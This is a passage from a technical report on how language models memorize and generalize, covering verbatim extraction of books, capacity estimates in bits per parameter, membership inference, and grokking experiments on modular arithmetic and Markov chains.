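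Estimates are less reliable for passages near the threshold than for passages with high probabilities. Unlike the Wikipedia test, the book comparison has no guaranteed false-positive rate, because its threshold is the highest score in one control book. Each threshold also applies only to the procedure that produced it. In the earlier study of 200 books, one passage from an unseen 2025 novel reached about 10⁻¹⁶ when the prompts were 200 tokens or longer, far above any of the four thresholds.

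When they required probabilities 100,000 times higher than the thresholds, 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* still passed. However, over 50 tokens, a model gains a factor of 100,000 by giving each token a probability only 26% higher. Reviews, plot summaries and discussions of a famous novel might provide some of that advantage without the model having stored the novel's sentences. A new novel by the same author has no such material in the training data. This difference is unlikely to matter for passages that the model produces once in every few attempts, but it could matter for passages billions of times less likely.

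### Failed extractions and the rest of the text

A failed extraction doesn't show that a text is missing from the weights, because a different prompt may succeed. Coverage of *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B was about 12.5% with 50-token prompts but nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. For some memorized text, every prompt that testers try may fail. A failed extraction also doesn't show that a text was missing from the training set. *Killer Instinct* was in Llama 3.1's training data, but the test found almost none of it.

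A successful extraction is evidence only about the passage extracted. Llama 3.1 70B can recite *Harry Potter*, but at the 0.1% cutoff testers could extract only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3. The model still predicts the other passages to some degree, and the test doesn't show whether it does so from stored fragments, general knowledge of English or both. The same limit applies to the odd-or-even task with 20 reversed answers. A model that gives all 20 reversed answers must have stored them as exceptions, but its 2,026 ordinary answers could come from either the lookup table or the two-state machine.

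## Controlled experiments: how much a model can store

Extraction tests one passage at a time, so even a thorough search can't measure how much a model has stored in total. To find the total, researchers train models on data they create themselves, and meaningless data are the most useful for this.

### Random strings

Suppose a program picks 64 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token takes 11 bits to encode, so the string takes 704 bits. If a trained model encodes the string in 100 bits, the model must have stored the other 604, because a random string has no pattern for the model to learn instead.

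Morris and colleagues trained transformers of many sizes on random strings, using more strings in each successive run. The models memorized nearly all of the small datasets, but once the dataset passed a certain size, the total number of memorized bits stopped growing. This maximum was proportional to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The mean was 3.51 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision and 3.83 at 32-bit precision, so doubling the precision added only 9%.

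By this estimate, a model with a million parameters can hold 3.6 million bits, enough for about 5,100 of the strings above. If it trained on 2,000 strings, it would memorize nearly all of their 1.4 million bits. If it trained on 20,000, it would hold only 3.6 million bits, an average of 180 of the 704 bits in each string.

A model with a billion parameters can hold 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) uses an open model of about this size, OLMo 2 1B, whose main training stage covered 4 trillion tokens. At roughly four bytes per token, that is 16 terabytes of text, over 35,000 times the model's capacity. Even if the text were compressed to 0.6 bits per byte, a rate that a much larger model achieved on news, it would take up 1.2 terabytes, about 2,700 times the capacity.

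The capacity averages less than a thousandth of a bit per token, but a model can use far more of it on some texts than on others. *The Great Gatsby* has about 270,000 characters, so even an uncompressed copy would take up less than a thousandth of the 450 megabytes. A model can therefore memorize a few books word for word while storing almost nothing specific about most of its training documents.

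### Why other estimates are lower

The plateau measures what models stored under one training procedure. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, object that Morris's team trained for a fixed number of steps, so doubling the dataset halved the model's exposures to each item. Some of the flattening might therefore come from too little training, in which case the true limit is higher than 3.6.

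Their own experiments give each fact up to 40,000 exposures and search much more thoroughly for good training settings. The facts are triples such as (Paris, capital of, France), but a program picks the third element at random. For each dataset, the team looked for the smallest one-layer transformer that could learn every fact. With 1,560 facts or more, these models held between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter, and the figure seemed to be leveling off. It is probably lower than Morris's 3.6 partly because the models had to learn every fact perfectly, while Morris's measure also counts partial information about strings that a model can't fully reproduce.

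The result also depends on which parameters we count. The largest dataset had 49,920 facts, or about 700,000 bits. The model that learned them had only 4,617 parameters in its attention and feed-forward layers. To store all the facts there, each parameter would have to hold about 150 bits, more than a 32-bit number can. Much of the information must have been in the embedding table, which lists the numbers that represent each vocabulary item and contained 99% of the model's parameters. Basareh and colleagues gave every entity its own vocabulary item, so this table grew with the dataset.

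Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much models store when facts appear in ordinary sentences. They invented people and described each one's birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer in randomly chosen wording. A birth date, one of 67,200 possibilities, takes 16 bits, and all the attributes together take about 47. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, models stored about 2 bits per parameter, or one person's attributes for about every 23 parameters. After 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. We should expect these figures to be lower than the figure for random strings, because they leave out anything the models memorized about the wording and because the models had to learn to recognize a fact in many different sentences.

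Allen-Zhu and Li also found that rounding the parameters of finished models to 8 bits did not reduce their capacity, though rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Useless text in the training data reduced the amount of useful knowledge stored far more. When only one token in eight came from the useful biographies and each useful fact had 100 exposures, the models stored one-twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Marking the start of every useful document with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of two. Web text contains much junk, so a model trained on it may hold far fewer useful facts than its parameter count suggests.

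The lowest figure here, 0.785 bits per parameter, comes from *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026). The models had about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters and learned one random label, worth 6.8 bits, for each four-token input. Training included strong weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters, and dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network. Both tend to discourage memorization. Song and Ye needed a reference value for their own small transformers, and they don't present 0.785 as an upper limit for the architecture.

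| Experiment | Data | What counts as stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random token strings | Every bit saved, including partial recall | 3.51–3.83 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random triples | Facts, if the model gets all of them right | 2.04–2.19 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | Invented biographies | Facts but not wording | about 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | Invented biographies | Facts but not wording | about 1 |
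| Song and Ye | One random label per input | Bits saved on the labels | 0.785 |

These estimates range from about 100 to 480 megabytes for a billion parameters. The difference matters to someone designing a model that has to know many facts, but even the highest estimate is a tiny fraction of 16 terabytes of text.

### Practice at memorizing

Random strings contain no patterns, but a model trained on them can still learn how to memorize new strings. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained transformers on 100,000 random strings of 100 binary digits, some of which appeared far more often than others. After 40,000 training steps, they replaced all the strings with new ones. Accuracy immediately fell to chance, then recovered much faster than it had first risen. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized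 some of the new strings after seeing them once.

The same effect appeared within a single set of strings. Models generally memorized the rare strings later in training, when they needed fewer exposures to each one. In 12-layer models, a string ten times rarer needed only about a fifth as many exposures before the model got 90% of its digits right. This pattern held over a wider range of strings in larger models.

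To locate the skill, Nguyen and colleagues combined parts of a one-layer model saved at different points in training. Attention layers combine information from different positions in a text, while feed-forward layers process each position separately. After training on the second set, the model had forgotten the first. When the team combined the model's new attention weights with feed-forward weights saved before the switch, recall of the first set rose above chance again. The feed-forward weights evidently held much of the information about particular strings. The attention weights identified strings from their opening digits, using a learned method that worked for both sets.

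This slightly complicates the capacity experiments, because the number of exposures a string needs depends on what the model memorized before it. Nguyen and colleagues measured only 0.5–1 bits per parameter in their own models, which they trained with a fixed learning rate. Their result may also help explain why larger language models memorize text after fewer repetitions. Better knowledge of language can't be the whole explanation, since larger models also memorized strings that contain no language faster than smaller models did. Nobody has yet shown whether practice has as strong an effect when the data also contain patterns worth learning.

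### Real text and the second descent

When Morris and colleagues replaced the random strings with text, unintended memorization rose with the size of the dataset until the models were full, then fell instead of leveling off.

An invented example shows why it might fall. Storing 50 bits of detail about one document lowers the total loss by about 50 bits. Suppose that a general pattern also takes 50 bits to store, but lowers the loss by 1 bit in every document. It then saves 10 bits in a set of 10 documents and 1,000 bits in a set of 1,000. A model with spare room can store both the detail and the pattern. If the model is full, replacing the detail with the pattern lowers its loss when there are 1,000 documents. Training loss alone doesn't penalize the use of memory, as we saw earlier, but in a full model each new bit has to displace an old one.

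As Morris's team increased the size of the dataset, loss on unseen text fell, rose and then fell again. This pattern is called double descent, and researchers usually plot it against model size rather than dataset size. The second descent began near the point where the dataset exceeded the models' capacity.

Developers of large models rarely see such a curve. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with scale, possibly because common training practices such as early stopping prevent it. Large models also train on far more text than they can store. If text takes 0.6 bits per byte, a model with a billion parameters would be full after about 1.5 billion tokens, and OLMo 2 1B trained on thousands of times as many.

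### Telling whether a document was in the training set

A document that leaves almost no trace in a model should be hard to identify as training data, a task called membership inference. The simplest method treats an unusually low loss on a text as a sign that the model trained on it. Morris and colleagues applied this method to models trained on datasets of different sizes and fitted a scaling law, an S-shaped curve, to the results. Under this law, the method is almost always right when the model's capacity is large relative to the dataset, and its accuracy falls toward chance as the dataset grows. The law predicted the results for models with up to 1.5 billion parameters fairly well. It implies that the method does no better than chance on the average document once a model has 100 or more training tokens per parameter, a ratio that many current models far exceed.

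Stronger methods do somewhat better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 reference models to compare a model's loss on a text with the losses of models that had and hadn't trained on it. They scored the method by the probability that it ranks a random training text above a random unseen one, where 0.5 is chance. For models trained once through their data at 20 tokens per parameter, the scores ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, with no clear trend by model size. The score was 0.699 for 85 million parameters, 0.547 for 489 million and 0.654 for 604 million. If only the ratio of capacity to data mattered, it should have been about the same at every size, so the scaling law, which Morris's team fitted to a weaker method, may not carry over to this one.

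Banaei and colleagues ran the cleanest test at a realistic scale. They repeated the final 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's training but replaced some documents with new ones from matched pairs, choosing one document from each pair by coin toss. The developer's original run used the same data apart from the replaced documents, so the model it produced served as a nearly perfect reference.

One exposure raised a document's log-probability by about 0.03 bits per token on average compared with its partner. Methods without a reference model scored within 0.07 of chance, much as the scaling law would suggest. With the original run as a reference, the score rose to 0.767, so the documents had left a trace that someone looking only at the loss would mostly miss. Even then, when Banaei and colleagues set the threshold to flag only 1% of unseen documents, they caught 3.8% of the inserted ones, or 8.8%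 with a refined score. Training on a collection was much easier to detect. With 13 matched pairs, a statistical test would detect it 80% of the time.

If each of the final 50 billion tokens left this trace of 0.03 bits, the total would be about 1.6 billion bits, which is within the estimated capacity of a billion parameters at 3.6 bits each. If all 4 trillion tokens had left that much, the total would be about 130 billion bits, or about 35 times that capacity. This rough calculation suggests that most traces fade as training continues. Banaei and colleagues observed such fading directly. Documents inserted early in the final stage had kept at most about a fifth of their peak effect by the end.

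Documents also vary widely around the average. When the team inserted papers up to 32 times, the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, and most papers became individually detectable between four and eight copies. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easy a text was to detect and how easy it was to extract.

### Does a full model have to generalize?

The original summary of Morris's results stated that "grokking" begins once a model's capacity fills. The word usually means generalization that comes long after a model has fitted its training examples. The 2026 conference version, *How much can language models memorize?*, drops the word from its summary but still describes models as starting to generalize when their capacity fills.

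The timing alone can't establish that full capacity causes generalization, because a larger dataset both uses up more of the model's capacity and provides more evidence about the patterns in the data. A model trained on only 30 of the digit strings in the odd-or-even task has plenty of spare capacity but very little evidence for the rule. If it generalizes after training on 1,500 strings, either the reduced spare capacity or the additional evidence could be the cause.

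One way to separate memorizing from learning the underlying process is to keep the data fixed and change the size of the model. Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, trained four transformers on single-digit addition and subtraction, leaving out the four problems that combine 5 and 7. The smallest, with about 1,460 parameters, solved the missing problems in all 40 attempts. The other three, with 5,260 to 10.6 million parameters, failed every time. On a separate list of 50 capital cities, the smallest model's accuracy was 8% and the others' was 100%.

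I would be cautious about this result for two reasons, although it looks like strong evidence that limited capacity forces a model to learn rules.

First, the test was narrow. It had only four problems, and the same small model got none of the additions and under 5% of the subtractions right when the numbers went up to 19. Second, the smallest model may have had enough capacity to store all the training answers. The answers to the 196 training problems range from 0 to 18 for addition and from −9 to 9 for subtraction, so they take at most about 830 bits to store. Even at Song and Ye's 0.785 bits per parameter, the model could hold over 1,100 bits.

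Barron and White also trained models on the sums and the capitals together. The capitals took up capacity without adding any evidence about arithmetic. The second-smallest model was then clearly overloaded, and its accuracy on capitals fell from 100% to 88%. Barron and White had expected the lack of capacity to push this model toward the rule, but it still failed on all the missing sums. So did the smallest model, which had solved them before.

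Basareh and colleagues found similar evidence using facts with a built-in regularity. In one dataset, every relation worked in both directions, as with siblings, so a model that learned this had only half as much to store. When the team tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the smallest model that could learn these facts was as wide as the one needed for random facts, so even models with little spare capacity didn't benefit from the regularity. After the team tuned the training settings more thoroughly, much narrower models were enough. Limited capacity may make a rule more useful to learn, but whether a model learns it also depends on how it is trained.

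A tight limit on capacity can even prevent a model from learning a rule. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained networks on mixtures of tasks. They proved for a simple case that the best network of limited width keeps the features with the highest product of task frequency and importance within the task. For example, a minor feature with a weight of 1/16 in a task that makes up 10% of the data has a product of 0.00625. The main feature of a task that makes up 0.25% of the data, with a weight of 1, has a product of only 0.0025. A narrow network therefore keeps the minor feature of the common task and drops the main feature of the rare one.

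In their experiments, narrow networks briefly learned a rare task whenever it appeared, then lost it as training on the common tasks continued. Wider networks retained it until the next example. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they inserted new tasks into the training text of OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks. So models with limited capacity seem to favor common material, and they can lose a rule that seldom applies as easily as a rare fact.

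Full capacity isn't necessary for generalization either, since some of Song and Ye's models generalized immediately with spare capacity. A more direct test would be to train models on a fixed set of text plus a growing number of random strings, which use capacity but provide no evidence about language. If generalization to new text improved as the strings accumulated, lack of capacity would be the likely cause. But the strings would also interfere with learning from the text, as the capitals may have interfered with learning the sums, so a negative result would be hard to interpret.

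## Controlled experiments: when generalization overtakes memorization

Alethea Power and colleagues first reported grokking in 2022, in small transformers that memorized arithmetic problems and learned the rule behind them much later. Grokking is useful here because the same network goes from memorizing to generalizing while its training data stay fixed.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. The inputs are two whole numbers from 0 to 112, and the answer is their sum, minus 113 if the sum is 113 or more (so 100 + 50 gives 37). They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training set).

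Accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100%. Test accuracy, measured on the remaining pairs, stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%. A researcher who stopped at epoch 5,000 would have concluded that the network had learned a lookup table.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the weights how the finished network adds. It treats the numbers as positions on a circle:

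1. It turns each number n into the angle n × k × 360°/113, where k is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wrap around the circle. It represents the angle by its sine and cosine.
2. It combines the sines and cosines of the two inputs to get those of the summed angle, using the school identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and its counterpart for sines.
3. For each possible answer c, it subtracts the angle of c and takes the cosine of what is left. The cosine is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other.
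4. It does this for five values of k, adds up the results and picks the answer with the highest total.

score(c) = Σₖ cos(360° × k(a + b − c)/113), with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

Angles on the circle repeat every 360°, so the subtraction of 113 happens automatically. With k = 1, the number 100 sits at 318.6° and 50 at 159.3°. These angles add up to 477.9°, which is the same point as 117.9°, the position of 37. However, k = 1 alone would barely separate neighboring answers, since 37 would score 1 and 38 would score 0.998. With the five values of k that the network used, weighted equally, 37 scores 5 and 38 scores about −2.

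Nanda's team tested this account by altering the network's outputs. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably, while removing all the others lowered it by 70%, so those other frequencies were slightly harming performance. Evidence about a network's inner workings is rarely firmer than this, but the circuit is only one of several solutions. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) recounts that other transformers learned the same task with a different algorithm, which its discoverers named "Pizza"; the one described above is called "Clock".

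Knowing the circuit, the team could look for it in copies of the network saved earlier in training. They measured how well each copy did using only the five frequencies, and how well it did on the training pairs without them. Up to about epoch 1,400, the network memorized and did not use the five frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, it relied more and more on the circuit for the training pairs, while the ordinary training and test losses hardly changed. From 9,400 to 14,000, the memorized answers faded from the weights, and test accuracy finally jumped.

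So the rule was in the weights for thousands of epochs before the test accuracy showed it. The stored answers were still there, and on unseen pairs they contributed noise that drowned out the rule. But as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training, so Nanda and colleagues couldn't have used theirs to predict when the jump would come.

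### Why the rule wins, and why so late

One of the two leading explanations, *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023), starts from the penalty on large weights. A network produces a raw score, or logit, for each answer and converts the logits into probabilities. Once it gets every training pair right, it can lower its loss further by making the logits larger, which makes its answers more confident. That generally takes larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. The paper calls a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with a small weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

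A memorizing circuit becomes less efficient as the dataset grows because it has to store each new example, while a circuit that computes the rule already handles new examples without changing. Similarly, a lookup table for odd and even grows with every number added, but the two-state machine stays the same size. If the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, the network will memorize first, and weight decay will then gradually shift weight from the stored answers to the rule.

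So there is a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. Varma's team derived several predictions from this and tested them on the addition task. They trained networks on random labels to isolate memorization, and found that the weight norm needed for a given logit rose with the number of examples, but not in networks that used almost only the general circuit. As they also predicted, a network that had already grokked went back to memorizing when training continued on a small enough subset of the same data, with test accuracy falling from high to near zero around a particular subset size. The strength of weight decay didn't affect that size, as the theory implies, because weight decay penalizes both circuits alike.

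This "ungrokking" is impressive evidence for the theory, since nobody had reported it before and it is hard to see why anyone would have expected it without the theory. The other new finding is weaker evidence, because the theory allows for it but does not require it. Near the critical size, a network might end up with a mixture of both circuits and middling test accuracy. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly did, including one that settled at 83%.

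The biggest gap in Varma and colleagues' account, which they acknowledge, is that grokking can occur without weight decay. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) builds its explanation on such cases. A network computes features, which are intermediate quantities derived from its input, and combines them into an answer. At first the features may stay close to their random initialization while the network fits the training data by changing how it combines them, which theorists call lazy training. If the initial features suit the task badly, the network fits the training examples but does poorly on new ones. Later the features themselves change, which theorists call the rich regime, and the network generalizes.

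In one case, Kumar's team used a function that depends on the square of a combination of D inputs. A network with fixed features needs on the order of D² examples to learn this function, while a network that learns features needs on the order of D. If D is 100, those are roughly 10,000 and 100 examples. A network with 1,000 examples could therefore fit them early and generalize only once its features had changed. Kumar's team observed this delay with plain gradient descent, no weight decay, and a weight norm that rose during training. They also showed grokking with a rising norm on modular arithmetic.

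Their account predicts that anything that makes a network less lazy will shorten the delay. The simplest way is to multiply the network's output by a smaller constant, so that the weights have to move further to fit the data. Changing this constant alone eliminated grokking in the transformer Nanda's team had studied. *Position* (2025) lists other changes that work, including smaller initial weights, larger target values and smaller inputs. Kumar and colleagues argue that earlier researchers saw a link between weight norm and grokking because large initial weights are one way to make a network lazy.

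The two explanations partly complement each other. Feature learning accounts well for the delay, and efficiency accounts well for which solution the network ends up with. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) combines them mathematically. In its account, the network quickly reaches the lazy solution, then drifts slowly through solutions that all fit the training data until it reaches the rich one. Weight decay triggers or speeds up this second phase. But the lazy-to-rich account does not obviously explain ungrokking, and the efficiency account does not easily explain rising norms unless something besides weight decay also favors the general circuit. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself favors that circuit.

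How much the norm matters was still an open question in 2025, when *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) called its causal role unclear. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, then derived a formula for the delay under weight decay:

delay ∝ log(squared norm after memorizing / squared norm after grokking) / (learning rate × weight decay)

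Doubling the weight decay should halve the delay, and in the 293 training runs the delay shrank roughly in that proportion. But the fall in the weight norm that accompanies grokking may not be its cause.

*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the norm has to fall before small networks generalize on modular addition. The team rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen level, and the networks grokked at whatever level they chose, though each 10% increase roughly doubled the time. The norm thus controls the speed, at least in these networks, but generalization doesn't require it to fall. This holds even though networks left to train freely generalized at almost the same norm each time, within 1–2% for different amounts of training data, as if they had to reach a threshold. The effect of the norm changed when the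 team added layer normalization, which rescales a network's internal signals and makes the size of the weights matter less. Nearly all large language models have some such step, so we may learn little about them from the norm.

### A race between two clocks

If memorization comes first in grokking because it is faster, then a model that memorizes slowly should learn the rule without delay. Song and Ye tested this by timing the two processes separately in two-layer transformers of many sizes. To time generalization, they trained the models on half of all division problems modulo a prime and recorded when accuracy on the other half reached 99%. To time memorization alone, they trained models of the same sizes on equally many examples with random labels and recorded when training accuracy reached 99%. They ran ten random seeds for each combination of model size and prime.

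For the prime 113, there are 113 × 112 = 12,656 problems, and half of them, 6,328, are in the training set. The vocabulary has 115 tokens, so each label takes log₂ 115 ≈ 6.85 bits to store, and all the training labels together take about 43,000 bits. Song and Ye measured a capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter for their transformers, so storing the labels requires about 55,000 parameters.

A model large enough to memorize the training set can evidently still generalize without grokking. The smallest models that solved the task had slightly fewer parameters than memorizing the training set requires, and models well above that size still generalized without memorizing first. With the prime 107, for instance, storing the labels takes about 49,000 parameters, yet a model with 137,000 generalized with no delay in at least one of its ten runs.

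Speed is a better guide. Larger models were faster at both processes, but memorization sped up much more steeply. Song and Ye found that its duration depended almost entirely on the share of the model's capacity that the labels would fill. Their fitted formulas give these approximate times for the prime 113:

| Parameters | Share of capacity the labels would fill | Epochs to memorize random labels | Epochs to generalize |
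|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 37% | 880 | 170 |
| 240,000 | 23% | 104 | 101 |
| 500,000 | 11% | 16 | 45 |

The time to learn the rule and the time to memorize are equal at about 240,000 parameters, more than four times the size needed for storage. Below that size, a model should learn the rule before it memorizes, and above it the order should reverse.

Across ten primes from 97 to 139, the measured crossing had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the model size at which grokking began. It also predicted these sizes better than the storage estimate did. Grokking typically began at a size about 32% below the crossing, so the crossing matched the order of the onset sizes more closely than their values. For the prime 113, all ten runs already showed a delay at about 138,000 parameters.

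That delay was as short as two epochs in some runs. Song and Ye define the onset of grokking as the smallest model size at which all ten seeds show any delay between reaching 99% training accuracy and 98% test accuracy, so many of the delays near the onset are tiny compared with the thousands of epochs in Nanda's experiment. Song and Ye also acknowledge that the correlation is partly built in, because the generalization time and the delay come from the same accuracy curves. The result's strength as evidence comes from the random-label times, which don't come from those curves.

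Song and Ye also tested their fitted formulas by extrapolating them. The formulas imply that for primes above about 168, memorization never gets ahead at any model size, and no size should grok consistently. At 193, 197 and 199, no model size they tried showed a delay in all ten runs. They found five exceptions at 173, 181 and 191, so the predicted boundary is only approximate. When they varied the training settings, they often couldn't locate the crossing or the onset, for example in 23 of 42 cases for weight decay. Their results for deeper models are inconclusive.

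Morris and colleagues originally used "grokking" for a change between separate models trained on datasets of different sizes, whereas the standard term refers to a change within a single training run. In Song and Ye's experiments, the models with the most spare capacity grokked, while models with less spare capacity generalized straight away.

### Recognizing a known source or estimating a new one

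Modular arithmetic involves learning one rule, but text comes from many sources. A model can match a new document to a source in its training data or infer an unfamiliar source's patterns from the document itself. In 2023, Allan Raventós and colleagues studied a simple version of this choice using regression problems. Transformers trained on a small number of different problems behaved as if no others existed, while those trained on enough of them could solve new ones from the examples in their context. Researchers have since disagreed about what determines this task diversity threshold.

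Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, used Markov chains to study when generalization overtakes memorization. In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current symbol, so a table of these probabilities fully describes the chain. They drew K random chains with ten symbols each and trained two-layer transformers on sequences from them. At any point in training, they could compare a transformer's predictions with those of four ideal predictors.

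An invented example with two symbols shows how the four differ. One known chain repeats the current symbol with probability 0.9, and the other switches with probability 0.9. The context is 01010.

| Predictor | Method | Probability that 1 comes next |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | Use the frequency of each symbol in the context | 0.4 |
| 2-Gen | Use what followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol | 1.0 |
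| 1-Mem | Identify the chain from symbol frequencies, then use its stored table | 0.5 |
| 2-Mem | Identify the chain from pairs of neighboring symbols, then use its stored table | about 0.9 |

Both chains produce equal numbers of zeros and ones in the long run, so 1-Mem can't distinguish them and averages their predictions. 2-Mem uses the pairs to identify the switching chain after a few symbols and predicts the right probability, while 2-Gen still has too few counts to be accurate. But if the text came from an unfamiliar chain that switches with probability 0.6, 2-Gen's prediction would approach 0.6 as the context grew, while 2-Mem would misidentify the chain as the known switching chain and keep predicting 0.9.

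Gibson and colleagues call the last two strategies memorization, although the transformer stores the processes rather than their output. A transformer that uses 2-Mem predicts fresh sequences from the known chains as well as possible, so it generalizes in-distribution, but it fails off-distribution.

Nearly all the transformers began with 1-Gen. What they did next depended on K:

| Number of chains | After 1-Gen | With long training |
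|---|---|---|
| Below about 94 | 1-Mem | 2-Mem |
| About 94 to 7,000 | 2-Gen | 2-Mem |
| Above about 7,000 | 2-Gen | 2-Gen |

The middle row shows the reverse of grokking. The transformer first handles new chains well, then loses that ability as it learns to recognize the training chains. Its training loss keeps falling throughout, and the training data doesn't penalize the decline because only unfamiliar chains require the lost ability.

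The lower threshold also seems to result from a race between two circuits. The time a transformer needs to develop 2-Gen hardly depends on K, but learning to recognize chains takes longer when there are more of them. Whichever circuit first predicts better gets more weight in the output and more of the training signal, leaving less for the other to learn from. At K = 94, where the two are evenly matched, some of 64 runs that differed only in their random seed developed 2-Gen early, and the rest never did.

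Gibson's team tested this explanation by changing the speeds. Slowing learning in the 2-Gen circuit, with the architecture unchanged, roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorization by giving the transformer the identity of the chain raised it tenfold. A fixed storage limit would not explain either shift.

Storage does seem to explain the upper threshold. The time before a transformer switched from 2-Gen to 2-Mem grew without limit as K approached about 7,000, quadrupling each time the gap between K and that value halved. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains the transformers had memorized, put the threshold at about 5,000. Both figures are extrapolations, because no finite training run can confirm that a network never switches. In a simplified version of the memorizing circuit, the limit fell tenfold when the team removed one layer from the part that turns a chain's identity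 into predictions, so that part seems to be the bottleneck.

The circuits also differ. For 2-Gen, the transformer uses an induction head, which finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and reads off what followed them. For 2-Mem, it averages information about all neighboring pairs into a single summary of the sequence. Replacing this summary with one from a sequence generated by another chain made the transformer predict according to that chain. But the type of circuit doesn't fully determine the type of learning. A network built around such a summary also learned to estimate new chains if it was trained on enough chains and the summary was large enough to hold a whole table of probabilities.

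These thresholds are not estimates for language models, whose sources are far more varied and have no clean boundaries between them. The experiments do suggest that researchers who saw a competition between speeds and those who saw a limit on storage may have disagreed because they were looking at different thresholds.

### Grokking in language-model pretraining

Li, Fan and Zhou report in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026) that grokking also occurs during pretraining, the main stage of a language model's training, when the model usually sees each text about once. They studied ten copies of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters, saved at regular intervals during pretraining. In each of four areas (math, code, common sense and specialist science), they took 10,000 texts from the training data and 10,000 benchmark questions.

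They counted a text as memorized once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalization, they briefly fine-tuned each copy of the model to follow instructions and tested it on the benchmark questions. They then grouped the texts by when the model had memorized them, grouped the questions by when the model's answers became reliably correct, and paired groups with similar content. In the math pairs they show, accuracy rose well after the loss on the matching texts had leveled off. This lag was longer for texts that the model memorized later.

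Li and colleagues also looked at what changed inside the model. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts. After the loss on a group of texts had leveled off, the model kept changing which experts it used for them, and the sequences of experts, or paths, became more similar for related texts. The average difference between paths correlated with benchmark accuracy at −0.93 to −0.98. This result rests on at most ten points in a single training run, and two quantities that both change steadily over time will correlate strongly even if neither affects the other.

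This is probably not the phenomenon that Nanda and colleagues studied. The main problem is the definition of memorization. As in the odd-or-even task, a low training loss doesn't show whether the model stored a text or can predict it without having stored it. Li and colleagues note that the loss may level off before the model has trained on the text. They attribute this to interpolation from other data and concede that earlier work might have called it generalization, as this report does.

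The comparison is also between two different tasks. In modular addition, the training and test problems are of the same kind, so a gap between the two accuracy curves must reflect a failure to generalize. Here one curve shows loss on web text and the other shows accuracy on benchmark questions after fine-tuning. A model could improve at both for the same reason and still start answering correctly later. Grouping questions by when they become reliably correct probably also makes the jumps look sharper, because each group will show a jump near that point. Li and colleagues also focus on the texts memorized earliest, which leaves more time for a lag to appear.

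A more basic reason for doubt is that grokking is impossible with unlimited data, as Kumar and colleagues point out, because a model that never sees an example twice can't do better on its training examples than on new ones. Pretraining with a single pass comes close to that condition, and Banaei and colleagues found only a very faint trace of a document after one exposure. A network in the middle of grokking scores near-perfectly on its training set and poorly on everything else, and nothing in Li's results shows such a gap.

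The direct test would be to track a model's loss during training on both its training texts and similar texts that the developers held back. If the model grokked, the training loss would fall well before the held-out loss. Li and colleagues measured loss on separate validation sets, but only to see how well it tracked benchmark accuracy, and the texts came from different sources than the training samples. The test would be most likely to find grokking in data that developers repeat many times, such as small collections of high-quality text, because a model can memorize that data before it learns anything more general.

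## Controlled experiments: models trained on a known hidden process

Nobody can list the hidden states behind web text, so evidence from pretraining can usually be interpreted in several ways. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating the training data from a process they designed. They then know which histories lead to the same future and can check whether a trained network treats those histories as equivalent.

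### A tree that grows and then merges

Van Rossem and Saxe trained a recurrent network on the odd-or-even task. Such a network reads one digit at a time and carries forward only its activations, which in this case are 100 numbers. If two strings leave the network with the same activations, it will respond identically to whatever comes next. Van Rossem and Saxe could therefore count each distinct set of activations as one state and draw the network as a state machine after every pass through the training data.

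At first the machine had only a few states and gave random answers. It then grew into a complete tree, with a separate state for every training string. The states began to merge around the time the training loss reached zero, and kept merging until every digit led from one existing state to another. The error then dropped for strings of all lengths at once.

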